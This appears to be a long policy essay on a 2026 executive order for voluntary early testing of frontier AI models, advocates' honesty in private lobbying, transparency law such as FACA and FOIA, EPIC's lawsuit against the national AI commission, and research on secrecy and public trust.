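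WIRED's sources gave the fullest explanation for the revival. AI companies and Sacks had complained that 90 days was too burdensome, but executives at several of the largest firms also told officials that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross worked to revive the proposal. On Monday, June 1, senior officials met at the White House, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept 30 days and approved the order that night. His aides finished the wording the next morning.

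These sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted credit. They also don't explain why 30 days was chosen. Some companies had asked for 14, so 30 may have been a compromise.

### How did the May draft get out?

Politico published the text a day after the cancellation, so its publication can't have been the cause. Many people may have had copies by then. Gizmodo's came from "a source with knowledge of the negotiations", which could describe almost anyone in the agencies or companies that took part, and Gizmodo thought the draft had leaked widely. Wide circulation probably made the leak easy, but it doesn't explain why anyone chose to release the text.

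A supporter could have leaked the order to show how mild it was, as the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) soon used the text to argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. An opponent could have wanted to publicise the 90-day window, and a White House official could have been testing whether a revised order would be acceptable. Who benefited is not a reliable guide to who leaked the order, because each side could find something useful in its seven pages. Someone else may have given Axios the details it published earlier in the week, while the signing was still planned.

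### Government by phone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May order was about as modest as federal action on advanced AI could be, yet a few calls had stopped it. They acknowledged its real drawbacks but thought the security benefits justified them. Their larger complaint was that the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about AI, so policy depended on whom the president had talked to last.

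They also argued that the government would stay involved in AI even if the order were cancelled. Officials would keep getting access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case, and would write rules in a panic after a serious attack. Kahn's report supports the first part of this prediction. The White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos with more companies, but hadn't applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, an almost equally capable model. However, Frazier had a stake in the argument, because he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had previously proposed a similar testing period.

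Sacks interrupted an orderly but closed process. Agencies and large companies had been included for weeks, while the public knew only what reporters could find out. His call hurt the negotiators most. If someone can apparently accept a text on Tuesday and get it cancelled on Thursday, other participants have less reason to bargain seriously and more reason to save their objections for the president.

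Those who welcomed the delay also had reasonable arguments. One anonymous source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", but Sacks made a more practical case. According to press accounts, he argued that companies were already cooperating with the government and that a review could slow them down and help China. A developer that took part would also release its models later than one that refused.

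Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model qualified and the government used the full 90 days, it would be reviewing about six at any time. With a 30-day limit, it would be reviewing about two. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves doubted whether the government had the staff for a 90-day queue.

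Sacks's fear that a voluntary review would become mandatory also looks more justified in hindsight. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill of November 2026 would make early access compulsory, with the same agency and the same initial 30 days as Trump's order, though its sponsors may have chosen these for their own reasons. But this doesn't show that the order was a trick. Its clause against licensing limited what officials could do under it, but the order couldn't stop Congress from passing a stricter law.

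Agencies had 60 days from the signing to design the framework, so the delay only moved their deadline from July 20 to August 1. It also gave the White House a version that more companies might accept, which matters because participation is voluntary. A 30-day review with six developers could easily reveal more than a 90-day review with only two.

### Whose objections counted?

Comparing the main objections with the signed texts gives a rough idea of who had influence.

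| Objection | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A president can't preempt state laws by order | Hall; Carson made a similar complaint | Lawsuits and funding conditions stayed |
| 90 days is too long | AI companies and Sacks | Cut to 30 |
| A voluntary review could become mandatory | Sacks | No new safeguard; the clause against licensing was already there |
| The Treasury is the wrong department to lead | A technology industry source quoted by Axios | No change |
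| Companies might be unable to share models with allied governments during the review | The same source | Nothing on allies, though the wait is shorter |
| Testing should be mandatory | Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Still voluntary |

Of the objections in the table, only the one from the companies and their ally clearly produced a change. They had access to the president, and he also needed the companies to take part, because a voluntary scheme fails if developers stay away. State governments had no such leverage over the November order, since they can't decline a federal lawsuit. Colorado could only threaten to fight back in court. The table can't show how much each of these reasons mattered, and it leaves out objections that people made in private before either draft leaked.

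Supporters of stricter rules influenced whether there was an order, though they didn't get the one they wanted. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relayed a Politico report of three camps in the administration. Sacks was in one, and another was led by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted tighter restrictions. Wiles and Bessent favoured voluntary early access, which is roughly what Trump signed. Public opinion appears to have been less important. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, but the question was too broad to show whether they preferred 30 days or 90.

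The reports name no state official, small developer or safety group among the early readers of either draft, so these people probably depended on the leaks. In November they had about three weeks between the leak and the signing, enough for Public Citizen to write a legal analysis and for Weiser to threaten a lawsuit. In May they had eleven days, and only because the signing had fallen through. If Trump had signed on schedule, the public would have seen the full text only once it was official, at least two days after companies did. Officials did not formally invite comment on either leaked draft, so they had no duty to read the responses or explain what they had done with them.

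Both orders came back after seeming to stall. The November draft sat idle while Congress offered a better way to reach the same goal, and it returned once that failed. In May, Kahn described the signing as indefinitely postponed, but Trump signed the order twelve days later. In each case, the people who wanted the order were still in office and the problem that had prompted it remained. Opponents of an order whose signing is cancelled therefore have reason to check whether either condition has changed. But these two cases can't show how often shelved orders return, because an order that the White House drops for good may never leak.

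## Should advocates say the same thing in private as in public?

In May 2026 David Sacks reportedly signalled to senior officials that he could accept the order on advanced AI models, then called the president to object to it. He may have changed his mind. AI safety advocates also tell different people different things, and they have argued among themselves since at least 2023 about whether this is honest and whether it works.

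### Three ways of holding back

Suppose the director of the nonprofit that wants mandatory testing worries most that people will lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves. She also thinks terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, but this worries her less. She could hold back in three ways when she talks to a senator's aides.

| Practice | What she does | What the aides may get wrong |
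|---|---|---|
| Choosing a small audience | Tells three aides what she would say on television | Nothing about her views |
| Choosing which true points to stress | Talks about biological weapons and never mentions loss of control | Her main reason for wanting tests |
| Stating a view she doesn't hold | Says a 30-day test would make advanced AI safe, though she thinks companies should stop building it | Both her aims and what the bill can do |

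Hardly anyone defends the third practice, so most of the argument is about the second. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour, who later devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, argued in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour expressly counted omissions and misdirection as lying, but he allowed exceptions, such as misleading a murderer who asks where your friend is.

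The researchers Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty nearly as broadly, counting dodging a question as dishonest if it fosters false beliefs. In a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), the philosophers Nick Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard define acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow." On that view, the director might be honest if aides expect every visitor to make a selective case. A scientist whom a committee had asked for a neutral assessment would have less excuse for being selective.

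Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants, described the second practice in a reply to Leahy and Alfour. He thought many of them said things they believed but left out other beliefs that would sound too extreme. They might sincerely argue for regulation because of biological weapons, for example. But if someone asked them directly about an AI takeover and they implied the risk was lower than they thought, Tyre would call that a lie.

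Even an answer to a direct question may not show whether someone is being candid. Another participant in that discussion brought up a Senate hearing at which Jason Matheny, then head of the think tank RAND, said he didn't know when asked about catastrophic AI risks. Some readers thought he had avoided the subject. One who watched the recording pointed out that the senator had ended by asking how soon such risks might arise, so Matheny may just have been unsure about the timing. None of them had evidence of what he privately believed, so they couldn't tell whether he had answered honestly.

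The director can at least check her conduct by imagining two aides comparing what she told them. Suppose she gives one version of her case to ten offices and another to ten more. That makes 100 pairs of offices that heard different versions. If each pair has an independent 1 percent chance of comparing them, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. She could easily explain why she discussed weapons with a defence aide and jobs with a labour aide, but not why she told one that her bill is all she wants and the other that it is a first step towards a ban.

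### The case for tailoring

Officials have too little time to hear everything an advocate believes. Akash Wasil found that congressional aides had roughly a hundred priorities. A reader of García Martínez's first account of briefing British parliamentarians said civil servants had advised him to leave a politician with one key point, or two at most. An advocate who follows this advice has to choose what to stress and omit nearly everything else.

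Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defended adjusting the delivery to the listener. He thinks people should state their concerns plainly when asked about AI doom, but make clear which claims the listener may not find obvious. For example, he considers "AI is a huge deal" easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". A speaker who treats both as obvious may seem to think the listener is an idiot, and the listener may then keep quiet instead of asking why anyone would believe the second claim.

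Advocates who make alarming claims can also lose access. Wasil, writing as Orpheus, thought that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct, although he also thought the local culture discouraged directness far too much. An advocate whom an office no longer takes seriously can't correct a bad clause in its next bill. Leahy and Alfour had often heard this reasoning from people who thought it would be great to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, but that a stop was infeasible. These people therefore advocated something feasible and kept quiet about the rest so that others would take them seriously.

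One argument for keeping California's SB 1047 moderate was that a modest request may succeed where a larger one fails, and may make the next step easier. In an online discussion with Nate Soares, who criticized the bill, one participant argued that a stricter version would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He couldn't think of anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, surely not the companies and investors who lobbied against it.

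Some people who don't call for a halt also have doubts about it. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Leahy and Alfour criticised by name, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, but usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another respondent said that a pause in training larger models might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, because developers could catch up quickly afterwards. A third compared the issue to climate change, arguing that scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm.

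These replies weaken the charge of lying. An advocate may believe that AI could kill everyone and still be unsure whether a pause would help. If she then doesn't mention a pause, she is withholding her uncertainty rather than a firm belief.

### The case for saying it plainly

Leahy and Alfour's better argument is that advocates who stay silent weaken those who speak. Suppose ten groups privately think that companies should stop developing AGI. If only one says so, officials can dismiss its position as fringe because the other nine have stayed silent. Leahy and Alfour said this had happened to them, with officials and companies telling them they were in a minority because others in AI safety were more vocal in supporting responsible scaling policies, under which developers promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. But the argument works only if the other groups share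 the belief, which some of the replies disputed.

Alfour also objected to arguing in private with people who aren't honest. In *On lies and liars*, he warned that an opponent who hears a new objection in private can prepare an answer without being embarrassed in public. This is a real drawback of private consultation, but someone who shares a rough draft privately gets the same chance to prepare.

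Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that bluntness also works better. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought it could start within three years.

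His other evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book privately had yet endorsed it publicly. Seven people are too few to show how most officials would react. The private praise suggests that some politicians also say less in public than they believe, although it may just be politeness.

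Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to design the bill around that danger. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill thought the opposite, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares noted that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had criticised AI regulation as a threat to innovation, new companies or competition with China, and concluded that they hadn't understood what the danger was. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die would look "fishy" if they asked only for annual reports, though the bill also included a shutdown rule.

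Soares admitted that the evidence fitted both his view and his friend's. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have distorted this memory. So an advocate who wants a law this year could reasonably choose different words from one who wants lawmakers to understand superintelligence.

MIRI's president also left room for compromise. He used "courage" to mean naming the main danger plainly, which he thought an advocate could do politely. She could tell a senator that he needn't agree with her, then work with him where their interests overlapped. Shlegeris recommends something similar, and the two differ mainly over whether an advocate may leave out the main danger altogether.

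More recent appeals have gone further. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged employees of AI companies who would privately prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most policymakers had never heard of the risk of extinction or what preventing it would require. He thought policy groups were worrying about respectability and persuasion when they should simply have told people. García Martínez's briefings support part of this, since most of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI. But an aide who hears about extinction for the first time can find it unbelievable, so informing her and persuading her are hard to separate.

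### Who seems to want power?

An official who discovers that an advocate left out their main aim may wonder what else the advocate wants. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, explained in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) why people might be especially suspicious of AI safety groups. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to act in ways that increased its power, whatever its motives. It raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, favoured people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, and tried to stop the release of some research and models.

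Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they often judge a policy by who would gain power from it. Ngo thought this was sensible, because people often invent good reasons for policies that benefit themselves. He thought it also explained the backlash against billionaire funding and the growth of a movement for open-source AI. He predicted that power struggles would become fiercer as AI became more important, and would draw in people who were extremely good at winning them.

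He therefore suggested putting more weight on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing safeguards against anyone gaining too much power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI, since more people would become worried as the technology improved. For the nonprofit, this would mean publishing its position and supporting limits on the testing agency's powers. It could still brief aides privately, but the aides could check the briefing against the published position.

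Ngo's argument can also become an excuse for timidity. A technical researcher writing in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a forum page kept by a campaigner for pausing AI, complained that policy professionals were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. The researcher thought this too was a way of seeking power, and that nobody would listen to people who reached the top without ever expressing an opinion. Ngo himself later criticised his colleagues for being too gentle. After leaving OpenAI, he wrote that AI safety had to "call a spade a spade" about the companies building AGI. His two positions are compatible, because a group can criticise a company openly without trying to control what happens next.

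A later reviewer doubted that legitimacy would help much. The reviewer argued that safety groups need AI to become a prominent issue to pass laws, but that American politics will polarise over it as soon as it does, however carefully those groups behave. The reviewer may be right about polarisation, but advocates still have to decide what to tell aides.

### The word "extinction" and Wasil's second thoughts

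When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to several staffers and members of Parliament, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word because leading experts had described the risk that way, and more than 100 parliamentarians eventually backed the statement.

They may have been right that the word "extinction" put people off. Nobody asked a similar group of lawmakers to sign a milder version, so we can't compare the 100 signatures with anything. Suppose 33 of 100 lawmakers sign the statement about extinction, and 60 would have signed one about "serious risks". If 20 of the 33 would later vote to restrain superintelligence but only 15 of the 60 would, the blunt statement was the better choice. The mild one would have been better if 30 of the 60 would vote that way. We can't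 tell which is true from the number of signatures alone.

ControlAI's statement is also less blunt than it sounds, because it says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have warned of extinction. According to García Martínez, an adviser who simply says that AI could cause extinction will have to prove it herself, and she has little authority to do so. If she cites those warnings instead, the listener has a reason to take the idea seriously before hearing the details.

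ControlAI made its requests in stages. Its statement asked only for regulation, and García Martínez's briefings focused more on a prohibition once lawmakers understood the problem better. But she said publicly, in the discussion of her 2025 account, that ControlAI wanted a regulator with the authority to prohibit the development of superintelligent systems. The campaign combined a frank warning with a moderate first request, so both sides of the debate can claim it as a success.

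García Martínez concluded that advocates should ask how many people feedback comes from, and should require much more evidence to change a core message than a minor one. This keeps a campaign from overreacting to a few nervous early readers. But advocates are most likely to be biased about the beliefs they care about most, so the same rule could make them ignore a correct warning for a long time.

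Wasil made the opposite choice in 2023. In meetings with congressional aides, he included loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI in a longer list of dangers, but rarely made them his main point. Looking back, he said he would probably emphasise them more. He had expected aides to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did, and some told him they were already worried about AI like Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films.

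He gave a more specific reason in a later review of that account. By then, he thought, Washington had accepted that AI mattered for national security, and advocates should explain particular dangers, especially misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The usual American response to a dangerous technology is to develop it before an adversary does. An aide who has heard only about hostile countries misusing AI could easily conclude that American companies should build it faster, but being first would help much less if the danger is that nobody can control the system.

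If the director leaves out her concern about loss of control, that can change what the aide supports and how strongly. This is a better reason to mention it than a general duty to share every worry. The director can fairly leave out her doubts about deepfake labels, but loss of control is why she favours testing over a race with China, and the aide can't judge the bill properly without knowing that.

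Still, Wasil's regret doesn't show that a blunter approach would have worked better in 2023. He found about four strong allies with the approach he used. Being blunter might have won him more, or ended some conversations early. During his trip, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction that he had helped to draft, and he began to mention it in meetings. Comparing his meetings before and after that wouldn't settle the question, because the statement made news and he was becoming a better briefer at the same time.

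An organisation could learn more by telling every office about both loss of control and misuse, but randomly choosing which one each office hears about first. It could then count how many offices in each group asked for a second meeting or help with a bill. Since only the order would vary, no one would have to hide a belief.

### What OpenAI told European officials

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. Perrigo relied on documents the European Commission released in response to freedom of information requests.

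The documents included a seven-page white paper from September 2022, according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI lobbied to weaken EU regulations on AI* (2023). In it, OpenAI explained that it released products with strict limits and slowly expanded what they could do, and argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The act places much heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* reported that amendments OpenAI had proposed appeared in the text the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023. That match doesn't prove OpenAI caused the changes, since others may have asked for them too.

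OpenAI replied that it had given officials an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft law, International Business Times reported. Among critics who read the white paper, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that OpenAI "got what they asked for", and Daniel Leufer of Access Now thought the company was telling officials to trust it to regulate itself.

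A company can consistently believe that governments should license the most powerful future systems and that GPT-3 isn't dangerous enough for the strictest rules. OpenAI's views may also have changed in the eight months between the white paper and Altman's testimony, during which it released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The documents therefore look more like evidence of selective emphasis than proof that Altman said something he didn't believe. But people who heard only his testimony would hardly have guessed that his company had asked Europe for lighter rules for products it was already selling.

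Anthropic faced a similar suspicion in October 2026 over its leaked draft bill. The company said the draft only put its published ideas into legal language. If that is true, Anthropic was asking for the same thing in private as in public, and its critics' complaint is about the policy rather than the company's honesty. Anyone can now check the company's claim by comparing the leaked clauses with the published proposals.

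## What do these practices cost in accountability and public trust?

Outsiders can check Anthropic's account of its draft bill only because somebody leaked the text. Most privately circulated proposals probably never leak, and this secrecy can harm outsiders in several ways.

Drafting a bill in private can leave affected companies with late notice, hide who shaped the text, and weaken public trust. Suppose the nonprofit and a few aides spend six months on the mandatory testing bill, and a start-up with nine employees first reads it on the morning of the committee vote. The start-up has lost its chance to object while the text could still change. Suppose instead that it had a month to object, but no public record showed that a large developer's lawyer had suggested the 30-day limit. People could then argue about the text, but voters couldn't judge the senator by whose advice she took. Even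 a sound bill may lose supporters once a newspaper describes the private meetings.

Losses of accountability and public trust need different remedies. Publishing a list of the senator's meetings a year later would reveal the lawyer's visit but wouldn't give the start-up another chance to object. If nobody ever hears of the meetings, the senator keeps her reputation but the start-up is no better off.

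### Which laws apply to which route?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) is the main American law on private advice from groups. It covers committees, panels and similar bodies that Congress, the president or an agency sets up to advise the president or an agency. These bodies must announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their papers available. Groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees are exempt.

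The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover a forum that advises only senators, so it didn't apply to Schumer's closed forums in 2023. It also doesn't cover an agency that asks several visitors for their individual opinions rather than a joint recommendation. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force was not an advisory committee, because only officials had a vote or a veto, even if industry lobbyists took part in its meetings. By that standard, the AI companies that discussed the May 2026 draft order with the White House probably weren't an advisory committee either.

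The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds, but it doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest advisers. An outsider is therefore more likely to get a draft if the Commerce Department has a copy than if only a senator's office does.

Lobbying disclosure rules cover contacts with Congress, but they reveal little about what anyone proposed. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, registered lobbyists report each quarter whom they work for, roughly how much money is involved, which bills or subjects they lobbied on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. They don't have to name the aides they met or attach the bill text they handed over. Many advocates don't have to register. If a nonprofit's director works 520 hours in a quarter, she counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact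 and spends at least 20 percent of her time, or 104 hours, on lobbying. She could give forty half-hour briefings, spend another 70 hours preparing them, and stay below the limit.

| Route | Open-meeting law (FACA) | Records requests (FOIA) | Lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-door briefing | Rarely, since visitors usually give their own advice | An agency's notes and emails, but not those of Congress | The client, subject and chamber, if the visitor is a registered lobbyist |
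| Staff-level circulation | Only if an agency sets up a group to advise it jointly | Copies that agencies hold, with exemptions for drafts | The same, without the text |
| Chatham House Rule meeting | Only if it advises the president or an agency as a group | Notes taken by agency staff who attended | Only lobbying contacts with officials |
| Trial balloon | No | Possibly an agency's emails about the plan | No, since talking to a reporter isn't a lobbying contact |

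In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 allows departments to withhold material about policy in development, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. The Act covers the two Houses of Parliament but not individual members. The national register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for clients, so ControlAI's own staff could brief more than a hundred parliamentarians without appearing on it. Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter, but they may describe the subject only as "AI policy".

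EU rules go further. Commissioners and senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists, who must first join a public register, and members of the European Parliament publish theirs too. Anyone may request documents from the main EU institutions, which can refuse if disclosure would seriously undermine a decision they haven't yet made, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Such requests revealed OpenAI's 2022 white paper. The public learned of it about a week after the Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act, but months before negotiators agreed on the final law.

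### Why governments protect drafts

Exemption 5 of FOIA, the American exemption for drafts, covers memos and letters within and between agencies that someone in a lawsuit with the agency couldn't obtain. Courts have read this to include records that officials wrote in the course of reaching a decision. Officials defend the exemption mainly by arguing that they would write less frankly if they expected strangers to read their drafts. For example, a lawyer at the Commerce Department might hesitate to write that her agency lacks the staff to test AI models. Courts have also worried that people would mistake an abandoned draft for government policy.

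The fall in questions at the Federal Reserve gives this argument some support. But the researchers who studied the committee thought openness had probably done more good than harm, so a loss of frankness doesn't settle whether secrecy is worthwhile.

The argument for protecting frank discussion also justifies less secrecy than officials might like. It applies to officials' own thinking, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that Exemption 5 doesn't cover letters from outsiders pressing their own interests. If a developer marks up an agency's draft and returns it, a requester may be able to get those comments even if the officials' discussion of them stays closed. The company could still claim that parts are confidential business information. The argument also weakens as time passes. Since 2016, agencies can no longer use the exemption's protection for deliberations to withhold records that are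 25 years old, but that is far too late to help anyone object to an AI law.

### How EPIC opened the AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, which also included the chief executives of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the head of AI at Google Cloud. The commission's recommendations could help or hurt their companies.

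According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without opening a meeting to the public or announcing one in the Federal Register. By September 2019 it had also received more than 100 private briefings. It published no agendas or minutes. EPIC requested records from the Defense Department in February 2019 and from the commission in September, then sued both that month. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order faster disclosure because EPIC hadn't shown that waiting would do irreparable harm. The commission's interim report, which criticised Europe's privacy law and called for more government access to data on Americans, came out before EPIC received any of the commission's records.

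The commission claimed that it wasn't an agency and that FOIA therefore didn't apply. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), McFadden ruled against it based on the wording of the law. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission in almost those terms. In the same statute, Congress had exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, from FOIA, so it evidently could have exempted this one too. The government warned that applying FOIA would raise separation-of-powers problems. McFadden answered that the law was clear, and that such concerns could help a judge only in choosing between two readings of an unclear law.

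The government then argued that the commission, having been ruled an agency under FOIA, couldn't also be an advisory committee, so FACA's rules on open meetings didn't apply. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McFadden rejected this too. He found that the commission wasn't an agency under FACA's narrower definition, which requires independent power, because it could only review and recommend. It could therefore be an agency for FOIA and an advisory committee for FACA, and had to both release past records on request and announce future meetings in advance.

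The government also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have made the commission exempt from FACA. McFadden noted that their appointments lasted only as long as the temporary commission, that they had other jobs, and that the full commission met only every other month. An earlier court had worried that an agency could escape FACA by hiring ten private citizens for two days, and McFadden thought the government's reading would make such evasion easy. On June 1, 2020, he ruled that the commission must announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

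| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The first 105 pages, including emails about a footnote criticising Europe's privacy law, with the correspondents' names removed |
| April 2020 | Papers from the closed working groups and a draft of the preliminary report |
| July 20, 2020 | The first public meeting, where the commission approved recommendations to Congress |
| November 2020 to February 2021 | Emails of Schmidt and other commissioners |
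| March 1, 2021 | The final meeting, where the commission approved its report in public |

The case gave the public earlier notice and more information about who wrote what. People could watch the commission's public meetings during its last seven months of work on the report, and later read some of what its members had written to one another. According to EPIC's updates, the emails showed how close Schmidt was to members of Congress. EPIC also noted that the working groups' papers mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once. But the names were removed from the emails about Europe's privacy law, so readers couldn't tell who had discussed the criticism.

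The lawsuit probably wasn't responsible for every improvement. The commission invited public comments on May 29, three days before the second ruling. Levine (2020) noted in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the commission had already decided in March to publish new recommendations every quarter. Pressure from the case may have contributed to both decisions, but the second ruling came too late to affect either.

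Openness didn't get EPIC the binding limits on AI it had asked for, either. The final report instead recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to consider legal limits on AI. But EPIC could at least make its case before the commission finished, which it couldn't do with the interim report.

It isn't clear whether the commissioners became less frank. Researchers could compare the papers from 2019 with recordings of the later meetings, as others did with the Federal Reserve's transcripts, but the commission moved from exploring a subject to approving a report during the same period, which could also explain any difference. The ruling left some room for secrecy. FACA's duty to publish records is subject to FOIA's exemptions, and McFadden accepted for the sake of argument that the commission, as an agency, might use Exemption 5 to withhold some drafts.

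Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the case ended with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees. Nearly 17 months had passed between EPIC's first request and the first public meeting. In the meantime, Congress had extended the commission by a year. Under its original schedule, it would have closed in October 2020, less than three months after that meeting. A small developer without lawyers could hardly have pursued such a case.

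### Do people reject decisions made in private?

In experiments, the relationship between openness and trust is more complicated than Bentham expected. He wrote, in a passage that Grimes and Harring quote, that if a government hides nothing, the public will "repay with usury the confidence you repose in it".

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, tested the idea with decisions in schools. Participants read short fictional accounts of representatives making a decision that affected the participants' everyday lives, and were then asked whether they accepted how the decision was made. The accounts varied in how much people learned about the process. In some, the representatives decided behind closed doors, sometimes giving careful reasons afterwards. In others, people could see the whole discussion, which went either well or badly.

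Giving reasons after a closed meeting made people significantly more willing to accept the process. Opening the whole meeting worked better than this only if the representatives argued respectfully and rationally. The researchers called it naive to expect that openness always raises trust, and kept that judgment in their 2014 article. In her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, De Fine Licht similarly concluded that justifying a decision can work as well as fuller openness, or better.

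This suggests that the senator could keep her early discussions private and win back much of the public's acceptance by explaining her choices. But the experiments measured acceptance, and a persuasive explanation can also make people accept a bad process. The nine-person start-up would still have had no chance to object. People in these experiments also could not check whether the representatives had given their real reasons.

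Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, tested whether secrecy itself reduces public approval of international agreements. In a representative German survey, they randomly told people that governments had negotiated an otherwise identical hypothetical agreement either openly or in secret. People were almost 16 percent less likely to approve of the secretly negotiated one, and the effect held for both environmental and trade agreements. Taken as a proportion, this means that if 60 in 100 people backed an open agreement, about 50 would back the same agreement after secret talks.

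Juhl and Hilpert tried to explain the 2015 and 2016 protests against a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States. Elected representatives could read many of the documents only in a secure room in Brussels. Juhl and Hilpert suggested that people saw this as a missing safeguard, since neither politicians nor the press could warn them about a harmful clause. They also noted that the European Parliament had rejected an agreement on counterfeit goods in 2012, partly because governments had negotiated it in secret. Fears about free expression also contributed to that rejection, so it doesn't show how much the secrecy mattered.

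The survey told respondents that the talks were secret, but in practice the public may never find out. If there is a 30 percent chance that they do, and support would then fall from 60 to 50 percent, the expected loss is only three percentage points. An author who cares only about public support might accept that in return for six quiet months, so fear of distrust won't reliably protect the start-up from late notice.

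How people learn about a decision also seems to affect how they judge it. In an experiment about a city council, Mackeviciute found that people who learned of a decision from a leak thought less well of it and were more likely to consider the procedure unfair and the council untrustworthy. But the council earned no extra credit for releasing the information itself. An author who expects a leak therefore has a reason to publish first, though only to avoid being judged more harshly.

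Other experiments suggest that explaining decisions has limits. Esaiasson and his colleagues found that politicians gained more by listening to people and explaining decisions than by following majority opinion, but people who disliked the outcome were hard to convince that anyone had listened. IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) described an experiment by de Fine Licht, with more than 1,000 participants, in which openness helped less in policy areas where decisions involved trade-offs between lives and other goods. A law that weighs a small chance of mass deaths against the drawbacks of delaying new software might well be such a case, but none of these experiments was about AI.

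### The fellows funded through Open Philanthropy

Outsiders can influence a draft through private meetings, but also by paying the salary of someone who works on it. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon had placed fellows with committees that deal with AI, including the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

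Horizon publicly named Open Philanthropy as a funder, and Open Philanthropy listed its grants in a public database. Senate rules also require an office to tell the ethics committee about anyone whom an outside body pays to work there for more than four weeks. But no public record showed which bills and clauses each fellow had worked on, and the public couldn't request this information from Congress under FOIA, which doesn't apply to it.

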